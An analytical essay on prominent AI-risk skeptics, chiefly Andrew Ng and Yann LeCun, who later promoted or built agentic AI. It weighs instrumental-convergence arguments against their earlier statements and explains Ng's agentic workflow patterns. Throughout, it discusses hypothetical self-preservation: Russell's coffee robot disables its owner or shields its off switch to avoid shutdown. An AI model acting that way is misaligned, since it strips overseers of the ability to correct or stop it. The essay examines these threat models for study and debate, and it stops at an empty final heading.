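# AI-risk skeptics who later championed agentic AI systems

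## What were the skeptics doubting, and what counts as an agent?

Some people worry about an "AI takeover", in which a capable artificial intelligence could escape human control and work against people, possibly driving them to extinction. A number of prominent researchers have rejected that worry for years, some of them with scorn. Several of them now promote or build AI agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out a series of actions to reach a goal, using what they observe along the way. The two positions look hard to reconcile because the machine in the takeover stories also pursues a goal.

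Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, has since 2024 promoted "agentic workflows", in which a language model works in repeated steps instead of answering in one pass. In October 2024, he wrote in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in his company's newsletter, The Batch, that takeover scenarios were "based less on science than science fiction". Yann LeCun, a New York University professor and Turing Award winner who chairs the start-up AMI Labs, still rejects extinction fears as "extremely destructive" and wrong, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (May 2026). Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, once argued that intelligence does not bring autonomy with it. He later co-founded and invested in Vercept, a start-up that built an agent for desktop computers, according to GeekWire's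 *Anthropic acquires Vercept in early exit*.

LeCun is a qualified example, because he dislikes most of the agents now on sale. In an April lecture that Brown University (2026) wrote up, he complained that almost none of them can predict the outcome of their own actions, and said this might make them dangerous. But he wants to replace them with systems that also plan actions "so as to fulfill an objective", as he put it in a Paris talk that Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribed.

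### The argument they rejected

In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a household robot has a single goal, to bring its owner coffee. It can't do that if it's switched off, so a robot that plans ahead has a reason to stay on. It also has reasons to keep its battery charged, to have money for beans, and to stop anyone from reprogramming it to make tea. These are instrumental goals, which are worth pursuing because they help with almost any other goal. If the owner decides she would rather sleep and reaches for the off switch, she is getting in the way of the robot's only goal. The worry is about a system skilled enough to foresee this and prevent it, since a clumsy robot would just be switched off.

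In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2016) applied the same reasoning to a chess robot. He argued that protecting itself, gathering resources, copying itself and improving its own algorithms would help it play good chess. He allowed for exceptions, such as a robot whose goal is to turn itself off. He answered the complaint that he was reading human nature into machines by saying that the logic holds for anything trying to accomplish something, including companies and bacteria.

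His word "drives" has caused confusion because it suggests an urge, and a common reply to takeover fears is that machines have no urges unless someone puts them there. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) pointed out that nobody has a "drive" to file a tax return, although filing one serves most people's goals. He granted that designers may build a machine that places no value on its own survival, but argued that under a fairly wide range of conditions it would still have a reason to survive, because it could not otherwise finish its work. Bostrom paired this idea, "instrumental convergence", with what he called the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A very intelligent machine therefore need not be wise, kind or power-hungry by temperament.

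Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, spells out two further steps needed to get from there to catastrophe. First, it would have to be hard for developers to be sure, before releasing a system, that they had trained the unwanted tendency out of it. Second, a system with superhuman abilities that sought power would have to be catastrophic for people, either because it took control or because of what it did while trying. Tarsney is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves.

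Thorstad (2026), another philosopher, makes the most careful recent objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He notes that defenders of the argument switch between claims of very different strength: that power would be useful to many agents, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue so much of it that humanity would permanently lose control. Only the last claim supports warnings of extinction. Thorstad remarks that money would help him with many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

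Alexander Turner and colleagues tried in 2021 to put the argument on a mathematical footing. In a simplified version, an agent can end up off, on in the left room, or on in the right room. These outcomes can be ranked from best to worst in six ways, and in four of them the agent stays on in the top-ranked outcome. Turner's theorems generalise this by showing that, for most ways of shuffling rewards among outcomes, keeping more options open is at least as good as keeping fewer, and shutdown leaves only one.

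Thorstad's answer is to replace the single "off" condition with a large closed network of harmless internal states in which the agent only counts sheep. By the same arithmetic, most possible goals would then favour entering the network and staying there. So either the danger is easy to remove, or we can learn little about what a real system will do by counting possible goals. This seems right as far as it goes, since an agent acts on the goals it has, and training does not choose those goals at random. Thorstad is less convincing about actual models. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. That is decent evidence that the model can recognise a monstrous plan when somebody describes it, but much weaker evidence of how it would act hundreds of steps into a task, when nobody has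 described the plan to it.

Tarsney takes a position in between. He represents ignorance about an agent's goals as a random draw from all the ways it might score outcomes, with no outcome favoured in advance, and asks what would be worth pursuing under most draws. Power qualifies in a sense, but in many situations no one can rank the agent's options by power without first knowing its goals. The prediction that it will seek power becomes firmer only where it has a real chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. The argument is therefore a poor guide to how an office assistant will behave, though a better one for a system far stronger than its overseers.

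### Degrees of agency

The coffee robot is an agent by assumption, but real systems are agents to varying degrees. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, score them from 0 to 5 on four scales: autonomy (how far a system acts without outside direction), efficacy (how much it can change and in what surroundings), the complexity of the goals it can handle, and the range of its tasks. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, gets a 3 for autonomy, as does Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model since superseded, when it has tools to use. But AlphaGo gets only a 1 for efficacy, compared with Claude's 3, because its actions affect only the game board. A Waymo driverless car gets a 4 on both scales, though it can only drive. The term "autonomous AI" covers all of these systems, which is one reason arguments about it make little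 progress.

Autonomy is also partly a design choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user, and shows how much it can vary when the model and tools stay the same. Its example is a request for a report on the economic effects of generative AI in the United States. At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the research while the agent suggests search terms and summarises articles on request. At level 2 the two divide the work as collaborators. At level 3 the agent does the planning and consults the user about preferences and sources. At level 4 it returns to the user only for a password, a problem it cannot solve or an approval that the user reserved. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read the activity log but whose only control is an emergency off switch, and the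 coffee argument is about whether that switch will work.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a scheme for organisations, relies on the same distinction. An assessment of what an agent can do informs how much autonomy to allow it, but does not settle the question. A very capable agent may therefore be supervised more closely than a much less capable one.

The most important questions in the dispute over AI takeover are who sets the goal, who picks the steps, how long the system runs before a person checks on it, and what it can affect.

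| System | Who sets the goal? | Who picks the steps? | How long does it run? | What can it affect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | The user, message by message | Mostly the user; the model composes each reply | One reply | What its reader believes and does |
| Scripted workflow | The user or developer | The developer, in advance | Until the script ends | Whatever the developer connected to the script |
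| Computer-using agent | The user | The system | Until it finishes, gets stuck or needs approval | Files, websites and accounts within its reach |
| System that sets its own goals | The system | The system | No fixed end | Whatever it can gain access to |

Vercept's product Vy was a computer-using agent. The Decoder's *Anthropic acquires Vercept to give Claude sharper eyes* describes the company's technology as working on the user's own machine, where it interpreted what was on the screen and carried out tasks. The table makes the border between a script and an agent look sharper than it is. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes several levels in between. A model may choose which of two branches a program takes, choose a tool and how to use it, or control the loop itself, deciding what to do next and when to stop. Any of these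 can be called "agentic".

Definitions of full autonomy also vary. For Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, it means performing all tasks without oversight. They treat the ability to generate one's own goals separately, as the highest level of goal complexity. Mitchell and colleagues call a system "fully autonomous" if it can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. Coding agents already write and run code, so how closely they fit this definition depends on how well the constraints hold. *Defining AI Agents*, a review from September 2026, still describes fully autonomous agents as not yet in operation, which is fair under the stricter definition.

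The danger of an AI system depends on how freely it picks its steps, for how long, and with how much in reach. Skeptics often reassure people that machines do not set their own goals, but even if that is true, it does not answer the argument. The coffee robot's owner chose its goal, and the trouble came from the steps the robot took to reach it. In the table, the robot belongs with the computer-using agent, the kind of system companies are now racing to sell.

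### Four ways to call the risk overblown

Someone who calls AI risk overblown may be making any of four claims, and different facts would prove each wrong. They can be compared with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's well-known version of the risk argument, which Thorstad reproduces. Carlsmith holds that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful agentic systems, that people will have strong incentives to build them, and that safe ones will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive. In his argument, some of the unsafe systems then seek power over people, with catastrophic results.

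The timing claim is that dangerous AI is too far off to be worth working on now. A skeptic who makes it disputes the date but can still accept everything else in Carlsmith's list. It is also the only one of the four claims that can become false just because time passes.

The no-drives claim is that intelligence does not by itself bring goals, self-preservation or a wish to dominate. Bostrom agrees with a narrow reading of this claim, which is close to his orthogonality thesis. The disagreement is about systems that have been given a goal. A skeptic who means that these systems won't seek power either is making a much stronger claim, and needs to explain why a robot told to fetch coffee wouldn't resist being switched off, since it can't fetch the coffee once it is off.

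The builders' forecast, which is about people rather than machines, is that developers will not build autonomous goal-pursuing AI, or will not build it without safeguards. This goes against Carlsmith's point about incentives. Of the skeptics' claims, this is the one a skeptic's own later career is most likely to undermine, because he may become one of the developers.

The last is the design claim, that ordinary engineering, or the way a system is built, can make goal-pursuing systems safe. Anyone who believes this has good reason to build agents, and building them well would be the best evidence for it.

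Speakers rarely say which claim they mean. LeCun dismissed the threat as "premature and preposterous" in a Financial Times interview that CoinGeek reported. "Premature" is a claim about timing, but "preposterous" could refer to any of the other claims.

### What would count as a contradiction

A later act contradicts an earlier claim only if the claim, as worded, rules that act out, so qualifiers such as "now", "by itself" and "unless" matter a great deal. An old interview and a new product can therefore differ sharply in tone and still be consistent. If the claim does not rule the act out, the speaker may have made the claim narrower or more precise, or dropped it without saying so, or the act may have no bearing on it. This test favors people who speak vaguely, because nothing can contradict a claim that rules nothing out. That vagueness is a fault in the claim, but it does not prove that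 the speaker has changed sides.

An imaginary engineer's company starts selling an agent that books a customer's flights and pays for them without asking. If she said ten years ago that no company would ever let software spend a customer's money unsupervised, she has contradicted herself. If she used to say that software has no goals, and now says that it has only the goals customers give it, she has refined her view. If she told every audience until 2023 that superhuman AI was a century away, and has not mentioned it since or explained why, she has dropped that forecast, though a flight-booking agent does not refute it. If she claimed that no computer will ever be conscious, the new product has no bearing on her claim.

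## What did Ng and LeCun say about goals and autonomy before the turn to agents?

### Ng's comparison with Mars

Andrew Ng's best-known remark about AI takeover is a joke about Mars, which he told in several versions over at least three years. The earliest version dates from February 2015, when he was chief scientist at Baidu, the Chinese search company. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview that Robohub (2015) reposted on 27 February, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Overpopulation would be urgent if settlers were one day dying of pollution there, but working on it now was not productive. Evil AI might come, he said, "maybe hundreds of years from now, maybe thousands of years from now".

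This claim is mostly about timing. Ng allowed that the outcome was possible but said he did not know how to work on something so far away. When the interviewer asked whether forty more years of progress might produce a sentient machine, Ng did not say what he expected by then, but replied that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". He pointed out that translation programs had processed far more parallel English and Chinese text than a person could read in a lifetime, yet still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it.

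In the same interview he distinguished intelligence from sentience. He said computers were getting more intelligent, but most people he talked to did not think the field was on the path to consciousness. In another version from 2015, quoted second-hand in the blog post *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* (2023), he said there is "a big difference between intelligence and sentience" and that killer robots are possible "in the far future".

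The distinction is related to the no-drives claim, but it does not answer the argument about instrumental goals, since Russell's coffee robot could predict what would get in its way without having feelings. The interviewer had brought up Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's warnings, and Ng may have thought the worry was about machines becoming conscious and turning on people.

By March 2016, the joke had become a line used at conferences. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported Ng's view that robots might someday be intelligent enough to worry about but were nowhere near that point. Ng added that he did not object to committees on the subject but did not want to sit on one.

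Ng's fullest written version of this view is *Andrew Ng Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, an answer on the question-and-answer site Quora, also from 2016. He saw no "realistic path to AI threatening humanity" because almost all the value of deep learning came from supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples that people have labelled, and the supply of labelled data limited how far that could go. He thought fear of killer AI was making policymakers spend resources on "a phantom" when they should be preparing for job losses.

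In the same answer, Ng hoped for a breakthrough in other kinds of learning, but wrote that "none of us can predict when there will be one". This weakens his timing claim, because if the breakthrough can't be predicted, he can't be sure it is centuries away.

Ng repeated the joke in an interview with the writer Martin Ford, published in *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018). In 2015 he had imagined people settling Mars "hundreds of years from now", but he told Ford he hoped for a colony within a century. He did not say that dangerous AI was closer too, and he saw no "specific progress toward AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with the breadth of human ability) and no significant risk of superintelligence arriving "in a blink of an eye".

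Ng was also on the board of Drive.ai, a driverless-car company, and he told Ford that somebody in Texas had just ridden to lunch in one of its cars. A driverless car chooses how to reach a destination set by its passenger. So Ng was already backing machines with a good deal of autonomy, which is consistent with his Mars joke.

### Ng's letters of 2023

In mid-2023 the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with LeCun. Ng replied within about a week in *Existential Risk?*, a letter to his newsletter's readers, where he admitted that he struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk for our extinction". He was blunter on Twitter, where he wrote "I don't get it", according to Fox Business'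 *Andrew Ng argues AI poses no ‘meaningful risk’ of human extinction*.

In 2015 Ng had seen no path to evil AI "from the stuff we work on today" and had spoken of a wait of centuries. His 2023 letter contains neither the Mars joke nor a timeline. He now doubted whether AI could cause extinction at all. This doubt was broader than the one in his joke, but he held it more tentatively. He respected some of the signatories, felt an "ethical responsibility to keep an open mind", and promised to consult people who disagreed and report back.

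Ng reported back in a Halloween issue of The Batch in October (2023). The people he consulted had described a criminal using AI to make a biological weapon, and an AI system inadvertently wiping out humanity, as humans have wiped out other species without noticing. Ng found these arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific". He wrote that he could not prove that AI won't wipe out humanity, any more than he could prove that radio signals from Earth won't lead aliens here to destroy humanity.

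Ng has a point about the burden of proof, because nobody can refute "it could happen". But his letter doesn't address a precise version of the argument that had been public since 2019, when Russell presented the coffee robot to LeCun as a small mathematical problem.

In a postscript to the letter in which he dismissed extinction fears, Ng advertised a new short course, "Functions, Tools, and Agents with LangChain", taught by the head of LangChain, a company that makes software for building applications on language models. He recommended it for teaching "a key building block for LLM-based agents" (LLMs are large language models). He wrote the letter some months before he began his campaign for agentic workflows.

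### LeCun wanted planning machines first

The phrase "later championed" fits Ng fairly well, but not LeCun, who described what this dispute would call a goal-directed agent nine years before he told the BBC that robots taking over the world were "not realistic at all". *Towards Human-Level AI*, his slides for a 2006 course at New York University, described intelligence as the ability to predict the world, including the consequences of one's own actions, and to pick the best action. The slides sketched a chain from a global goal to a sequence of large actions, then to smaller ones and finally to motor commands.

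In his 2016 keynote *Predictive Learning*, LeCun argued that machines must learn to predict the world before they can plan in it. The following January, in *A Path to AI*, LeCun (2017) described the parts of an agent that plans this way. One part proposes actions, a simulator of the world predicts what each would lead to, and a critic estimates the cost. The agent then takes the action with the lowest predicted cost.

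In those slides, LeCun also gave his answer to the safety problem, five years before his 2022 paper described the architecture at length. He divided the objective into a "hardwired, immutable 'safeguard' objective", which he likened to instinct, and a trainable part that estimates what the machine's human trainers value. The trainable part learns by trying to tell the trainers' actions from the agent's, while the agent tries to minimize the objective, which pushes it to act more like its trainers. LeCun said that for once he agreed with Stuart Russell.

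While running Facebook's AI research, LeCun told Communications of the ACM that one of his interests was "autonomous AI systems whose behavior is not directly controlled by a person". He wanted them to make decisions and adapt to new circumstances on their own. When Ford asked him whether human-level general AI was inevitable, he said there was "no question about that", though it might take fifty years or a hundred.

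LeCun also dismissed the idea of an AI takeover during this period, most famously in a BBC interview by Wakefield (2015), in *Intelligent Machines*. He argued that humans do bad things to each other because evolution gave them an instinct for self-preservation and a need for food, which leads to a need for power. There was "absolutely no reason to build robots that have the same kind of drives". According to a caption on the article, LeCun thinks killer robots "will remain the preserve of Hollywood movies", which sounds like a prediction about what people will build. His own sentence is about what people have reason to build, and it concerns humanlike drives rather than goals. Earlier in the interview, he had described a long-held dream of an "intelligent agent" that would organise meetings with friends and look things up.

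In a Quora session the next year, LeCun did not rule out an AI catastrophe but said "we would have to be very stupid to let that happen", as reported in City AM's *Facebook’s AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat to humanity*. *Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away From Matching the Human Brain* (Castellanos, 2017) reported his view that robots would not take over the world, at least not soon.

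LeCun's answers about goals, as opposed to drives, were weaker in these years. In Axios' *Facebook's Yann LeCun*, an interviewer asked him about a hedge-fund program that maximises returns by buying up food and then destroying the rest of the world's supply. Such a program could do this without being given greed or aggression. LeCun answered that society has rules and laws to restrain companies that maximise profit, and that engineers would learn to make AI reliable as they had learned to build aeroplanes that don't crash. His answer relied on good design and, to some extent, on regulators, but he did not say why laws written for companies would catch such a program in time.

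### "Don't Fear the Terminator"

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a September 2019 article in Scientific American, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued at length that AI has no drives of its own. They said people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate because the two went together in the history of our species. Intelligence helped violent primates rise in status, but it "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". AI systems never went through natural selection, so they did not need to evolve a survival instinct.

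Zador and LeCun concluded from animal behavior that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Orangutans are highly intelligent and live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants cooperate in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates.

All this supports the narrow reading of the claim, which Bostrom had already accepted, but it is a much weaker answer to the worry about machines that have a goal. Zador and LeCun define intelligence as the ability to apply knowledge and skills "in pursuit of a goal", and they expect intelligence to "serve whatever goals we set for it". They never discuss what a machine would do to protect its chance of reaching a goal.

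The article also predicts that AI "almost certainly will" be weaponised, so it is hard to read as a forecast that people will show restraint. In its worst case, armies of superintelligent robots fight a third world war, still under human command.

### The exchange with Russell

LeCun posted the article on Facebook. In the comments, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces, Elliot Olds raised an objection that the article had left out. He said that a machine told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being shut down, because shutdown would interfere with the goal. He added that he had never seen LeCun address this directly.

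Russell then restated his coffee robot as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions that move it between situations and collects rewards. The robot is rewarded only for fetching the coffee. A human has some chance of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

Some algebra shows why he called the result "a simple mathematical observation". If delivering the coffee is worth 1 and there is a chance *p* that the human switches the robot off first, leaving her alone has an expected value of 1 − *p*, and pressing the button has an expected value of 1. Pressing is better however small *p* is, even if nobody has programmed the robot with hatred, ambition or fear of death.

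Bengio asked LeCun to respond, and LeCun gave five answers. He said that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to protect itself, so its owner can turn it off. He said a designer "would have to be unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguard terms, and "rather incompetent" to leave out a way of adding new terms when unforeseen bad behaviour appeared. He also argued that even a superintelligent machine has a body that people can attack. Finally, he said a second machine with similar computing resources, built only to neutralise the first, would win "every time" because specialised machines beat general ones.

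LeCun said he understood instrumental goals perfectly well, but thought they would matter only in "a fantasy world" where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines yet foolish enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards".

The first of the five answers works for a single cup of coffee but fails for any job without an end, such as Olds's stock-market program. The last two assume that people notice the danger in time, and the fifth needs the second machine to be safe too. LeCun offered no support for "every time" beyond the general rule about specialists. The second and third answers are the strongest, and the model shows how they would work. If the robot is penalized by *c* for pressing the button, pressing is then worth 1 − *c*, and the robot leaves the human alone whenever *c* is larger than *p*.

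Zador attacked the example instead. He asked why killing the human should count as the best solution, since the victims might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. He added that an all-powerful robot could just put a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that pressing the button *was* the best solution in the model he had defined, and that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things safety researchers are trying to avoid. Zador had unintentionally shown the weakness of a simple penalty, because *c* applies to the button and does nothing about the force field, which the designer hadn't thought of.

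LeCun still maintained that the behaviour Russell feared was "easily avoidable by simple terms in the objective". He compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes would kill people, and asked why anyone would be so stupid as to leave out the brakes. Francesca Rossi, another participant, similarly asked why people would build machines that do not share their values.

"That's what we are doing, all the time," Russell answered. His example was social media, where companies had built systems to maximise clicks. LeCun, who worked for Facebook, objected that it had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people and had changed it because it was wrong.

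Russell was right that capable engineers had shipped a bad objective. But LeCun could fairly reply that they had also fixed it, and that he had never promised there would be no mistakes. He noted that early jetliners lost their wings and early cars had no seat belts.

Late in the thread, LeCun said he thought the two of them agreed that nobody can foresee everything a fixed set of incentives will lead to, so objectives must be open to change and people must change them when harm appears. He said they disagreed about the risk of accidentally producing very powerful systems with bad objectives that were "(somehow) un-modifiable".

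The main point in dispute is how an objective could become unmodifiable, and the bracketed "somehow" skips it. Instrumental convergence offers an explanation, which is that the coffee robot has a reason to resist being reprogrammed. LeCun replied at one point that handlers can modify a machine's firmware directly, but this holds only if the machine lets them or cannot stop them.

LeCun also argued that the debate was premature. "Essentially no AI system today is autonomous," he wrote, because engineers train systems in advance and the systems then carry out their task without regard to the objective. He added that nobody had a good design for a machine that could invent new strategies to reach its objective in the real world. Until someone did, he thought, they were "arguing about the sex of angels", a proverbially pointless debate. Russell countered that a wrong objective would be a problem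 once systems got better at reaching their objectives, and that people could see this without knowing how the systems would do it. LeCun's description of AI was reasonable in 2019, but it is less reassuring now that companies sell agents that work out their own steps.

### Did either man say that nobody would build it?

People often remember the skeptics as having said that nobody would build autonomous, goal-pursuing AI. Three different predictions are easy to run together here.

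| Prediction | Ng | LeCun |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody will build it | Not found | Not found; he wanted to build it himself |
| Nobody sensible will build it without safeguards | Not found | Yes, most clearly in 2016 and 2019 |
| It is not coming soon | Yes, from 2015 to 2018 | Yes, from 2015 to 2023 |

Neither Ng nor LeCun makes the first prediction, the strong form of the builders' forecast, in any of these interviews, slides, articles or letters. Such a remark may still turn up elsewhere, but it would contradict what both men were saying in public at the time.

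Ng hardly discussed the motives of AI builders. He came closest in June 2023, when he complained about regulators spending time on stopping AI from launching nuclear weapons by itself, "which no nuclear power has publicly considered". He was describing what a few governments had announced by then, and he made no prediction about companies or agents.

LeCun made the second prediction, although he often only implied it. Calling a designer who omits safeguards "unbelievably stupid" is a judgment, and it becomes a forecast only if the people who build powerful AI are not stupid. LeCun supplied that premise in 2016, when he said that if humans were smart enough to build superhuman machines, "chances are we will not be stupid enough to give them infinite power". In 2019 he went further and described careless designers as belonging to a fantasy world.

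LeCun gave the shortest version of his argument in June 2023, at a press event in Paris covered by Fortune (2023). He said people would still be able to switch off the data centre that an AI ran in, and that if a system turned out to be unsafe, "you just don't build it". This is the closest he came to predicting restraint, though he was talking about unsafe machines rather than autonomous ones. Such restraint would also require someone to recognise the danger before the system is running, and everyone who could build it to stop.

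Bengio had questioned both conditions four years earlier. He was willing to believe that researchers might learn to give machines the right values, but he asked how anyone could guarantee that nobody would act stupidly, or "more likely, greedily", and release a dangerous system anyway. LeCun replied that defensive AI systems could police other AI systems. His answer gave up the guarantee that Bengio had asked for, because it assumed that somebody had already built a dangerous system.

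LeCun's prediction could therefore turn out wrong if a capable developer left out the safeguards to save time or money. If developers included them and the machine found a way around them, his prediction would still hold, but his claim that such safeguards are easy to design would be wrong.

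## What did Andrew Ng promote from 2024, and how do agentic workflows work?

On 20 March 2024, Ng predicted in his letter in The Batch (2024) that AI agent workflows would "drive massive AI progress this year", perhaps more than the next generation of underlying models. He made the same prediction that day in a talk in San Francisco, at an event that the venture capital firm Sequoia hosted for 100 founders and researchers (*AI Ascent 2024*).

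Ng thought people were getting too little out of language models because they took the first answer. He compared this to asking someone to type an essay from start to finish without using backspace. Human writers make an outline, look things up, write a draft, check it for weak arguments and revise it. Ng wanted developers to write programs that take a model through similar steps, calling it again for each one.

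Ng promoted techniques that others had invented. In *What's next for AI agentic workflows featuring Andrew Ng of AI Fund*, the blogger lijiang tracked down the eight research papers Ng cited in the talk, all from 2022 or 2023. Ng sorted this work into four patterns (reflection, tool use, planning and multi-agent collaboration) and explained them one by one in his letters over the following weeks.

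### The four patterns

Reflection is the simplest of these design patterns. Ng illustrated it with the example of writing code in his letter of 27 March, *Agentic Design Patterns Part 2, Reflection*. A program prompts the model to write code for some task. It then sends that code back in a new prompt, with instructions to check it for correctness, style and efficiency and to suggest improvements. Next, it sends the model both the code and the criticism, with instructions to rewrite the code. The program can repeat the criticism and the rewrite as often as the developer likes.

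The critic is often the same model as the writer, so it may miss the same errors, and Ng said only that it "sometimes" spots problems. He suggested giving it outside evidence, such as by running code through unit tests, which compare its output with known right answers, or by searching the web to check the facts in a text. A developer can also set up two agents, one to write and the other to criticise. None of this retrains the model. In Reflexion, for example, one of the systems Ng cited, the program adds a written summary of what went wrong to the next request, as lijiang notes.

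A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to run tools for it. Ng explained the mechanism in *Agentic Design Patterns Part 3, Tool Use*, on 3 April. The developer's request describes the available tools, such as a web search or a way of running code. When the model needs a tool, it writes a line in an agreed format that names the tool and the input. Ordinary software detects the line, runs the tool, and adds the result to the text that the model sees next. For example, a model of that period would probably get the answer wrong if a user asked what $100 would become after 12 years at 7% compound interest and it answered directly. With a tool, the model writes out 100 × 1.07¹², the software calculates the result, and the model reports about $225.

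Under this arrangement, the model can't search, send or delete anything until ordinary software carries out its request, so the developer can add safety checks at that step. Ng was writing about usefulness, and he listed sending email and changing calendar entries among the functions developers were already connecting to models. Some systems had hundreds of tools, too many to describe in one request to the model, so the software first had to pick out the relevant ones.

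With planning, the model also decides what order to do things in. *Agentic Design Patterns Part 4, Planning*, the letter of 10 April, gives the example of a user who supplies a picture of a boy and wants a picture of a girl in the same pose. The model plans two steps, extracting the boy's pose and then drawing a girl from it, and the software calls a tool for each. Ng recommended planning for complex tasks that a developer can't break into steps in advance.

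Ng illustrated this with an on-stage demonstration of a research agent that had always used web search in his private tests. This time the search service returned an error because the agent had exceeded its request limit. Ng expected to fail in public, but the agent switched to a Wikipedia search tool he had forgotten giving it and finished the job. He wrote that "it's a beautiful thing" when an agent does something its developer had not anticipated and succeeds. He admitted in the same letter that he found it hard to predict what planning systems would do.

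Multi-agent collaboration divides a large job among several agents. In a software project, one might act as the engineer, another as the product manager and another as the tester, although all may be the same model with different instructions. Each has its own task and memory and can ask the others for help. In *Agentic Design Patterns Part 5, Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Ng said that this worked partly because a model does better when it focuses on one thing, and partly because it helps developers divide the problem into parts. One of his examples was ChatDev, a simulated software company whose developers reported that it could produce a program in under seven minutes for less than a dollar.

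Ng compared working with AI agents to managing staff, and remarked lightly that the damage from mismanaging an agent was "much lower" than from mismanaging people. This was fair for the systems of early 2024, but how long it stays true depends on what agents can access.

| Pattern | What the model decides | What the developer can fix | Ng's verdict in spring 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | What is wrong with a draft and how to rewrite it | The order of steps and the number of rounds | Fairly reliable |
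| Tool use | Which tool to call, and with what input | Which tools exist and what they may touch | Fairly reliable |
| Planning | Which steps to take, and in what order | The task and the tools | Less mature, hard to predict |
| Multi-agent collaboration | How to do each part, and when to ask another agent for help | The roles and who may talk to whom | Hard to predict, especially if agents interact freely |

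Ng trusted the patterns less the more they left to the model.

### The coding figures

Ng's main evidence came from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems graded automatically by unit tests. In one pass, GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT, solved 48.1% of them, and its successor GPT-4 solved 67.0%. With an agent loop around it, GPT-3.5 solved up to 95.1%. Adding the loop seemed to improve results more than moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

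Ng's team gathered these results from a number of research teams rather than running the experiments itself, and "up to" means 95.1% was the best result. The comparison also favours the loop, because GPT-4 had a single pass while the weaker model could revise its work. It shows that a loop can make up for a weaker model, but not that loops matter more than models in general, since developers can put a loop around the better model too.

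Ng also thought that a slightly worse model that generates text quickly might beat a better one that generates it slowly, according to the automatic summary of his talk in Video Highlight's *What's next for AI agentic workflows ft. Andrew Ng of AI Fund*. This makes sense for a loop, where most of the text is for the model's own use and the next step doesn't have to wait for a person to read it.

Both models are long out of date, and when scores are this close to 100%, a benchmark can't distinguish newer models well. The figures are still useful for understanding why loops help, and part of the explanation is simple arithmetic.

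### Why trying again helps

Suppose a model solves a problem 48% of the time, each attempt is independent, and tests catch every wrong answer. The system fails only if every attempt fails, so its chance of success within *k* attempts is 1 − 0.52ᵏ. That is 73% for two attempts, 86% for three and 96% for five.

On these assumptions, GPT-3.5 would need no reflection to overtake GPT-4's single-pass score by its second attempt and, by its fifth, to reach the best result Ng quoted. But GPT-4 would reach 96% in only three attempts if it could also retry.

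Real failures aren't independent, because a model that misunderstands a problem tends to misunderstand it again. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard, and the model solves the easy ones 80% of the time and the hard ones 16% of the time. The average is still 48%. After five attempts, though, it will have solved nearly all of the easy problems but only 58% of the hard ones, or 79% overall instead of 96%. In the extreme case, where it always solves 48% of the problems and never solves the rest, the total stays at 48% however many times it tries.

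Tests also miss errors. If they accept one wrong answer in five, the system will sometimes stop early with a bad result, and its success rate can never exceed 82%, however many attempts it makes. The problem is bigger outside benchmarks, where there may be no tests at all. Even code that passes its tests can be something nobody would want to use. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents' scores drop substantially when graders assess the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

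A good loop can also do better than the formula. The model can use the error message from a failed test to see what went wrong, so its next attempt may have a better chance than its last. This is why the model reflects instead of repeating the request.

The formula also leaves out the harm a failure can do. If a program fails its tests on someone's laptop, the system can safely throw it away, but it can't take back an email to a customer or restore a deleted database that has no backup. Ng's favourite evidence came entirely from drafts, where retrying works well, but retrying is a poor strategy for actions that nobody can undo.

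### Where agents stand in late 2026

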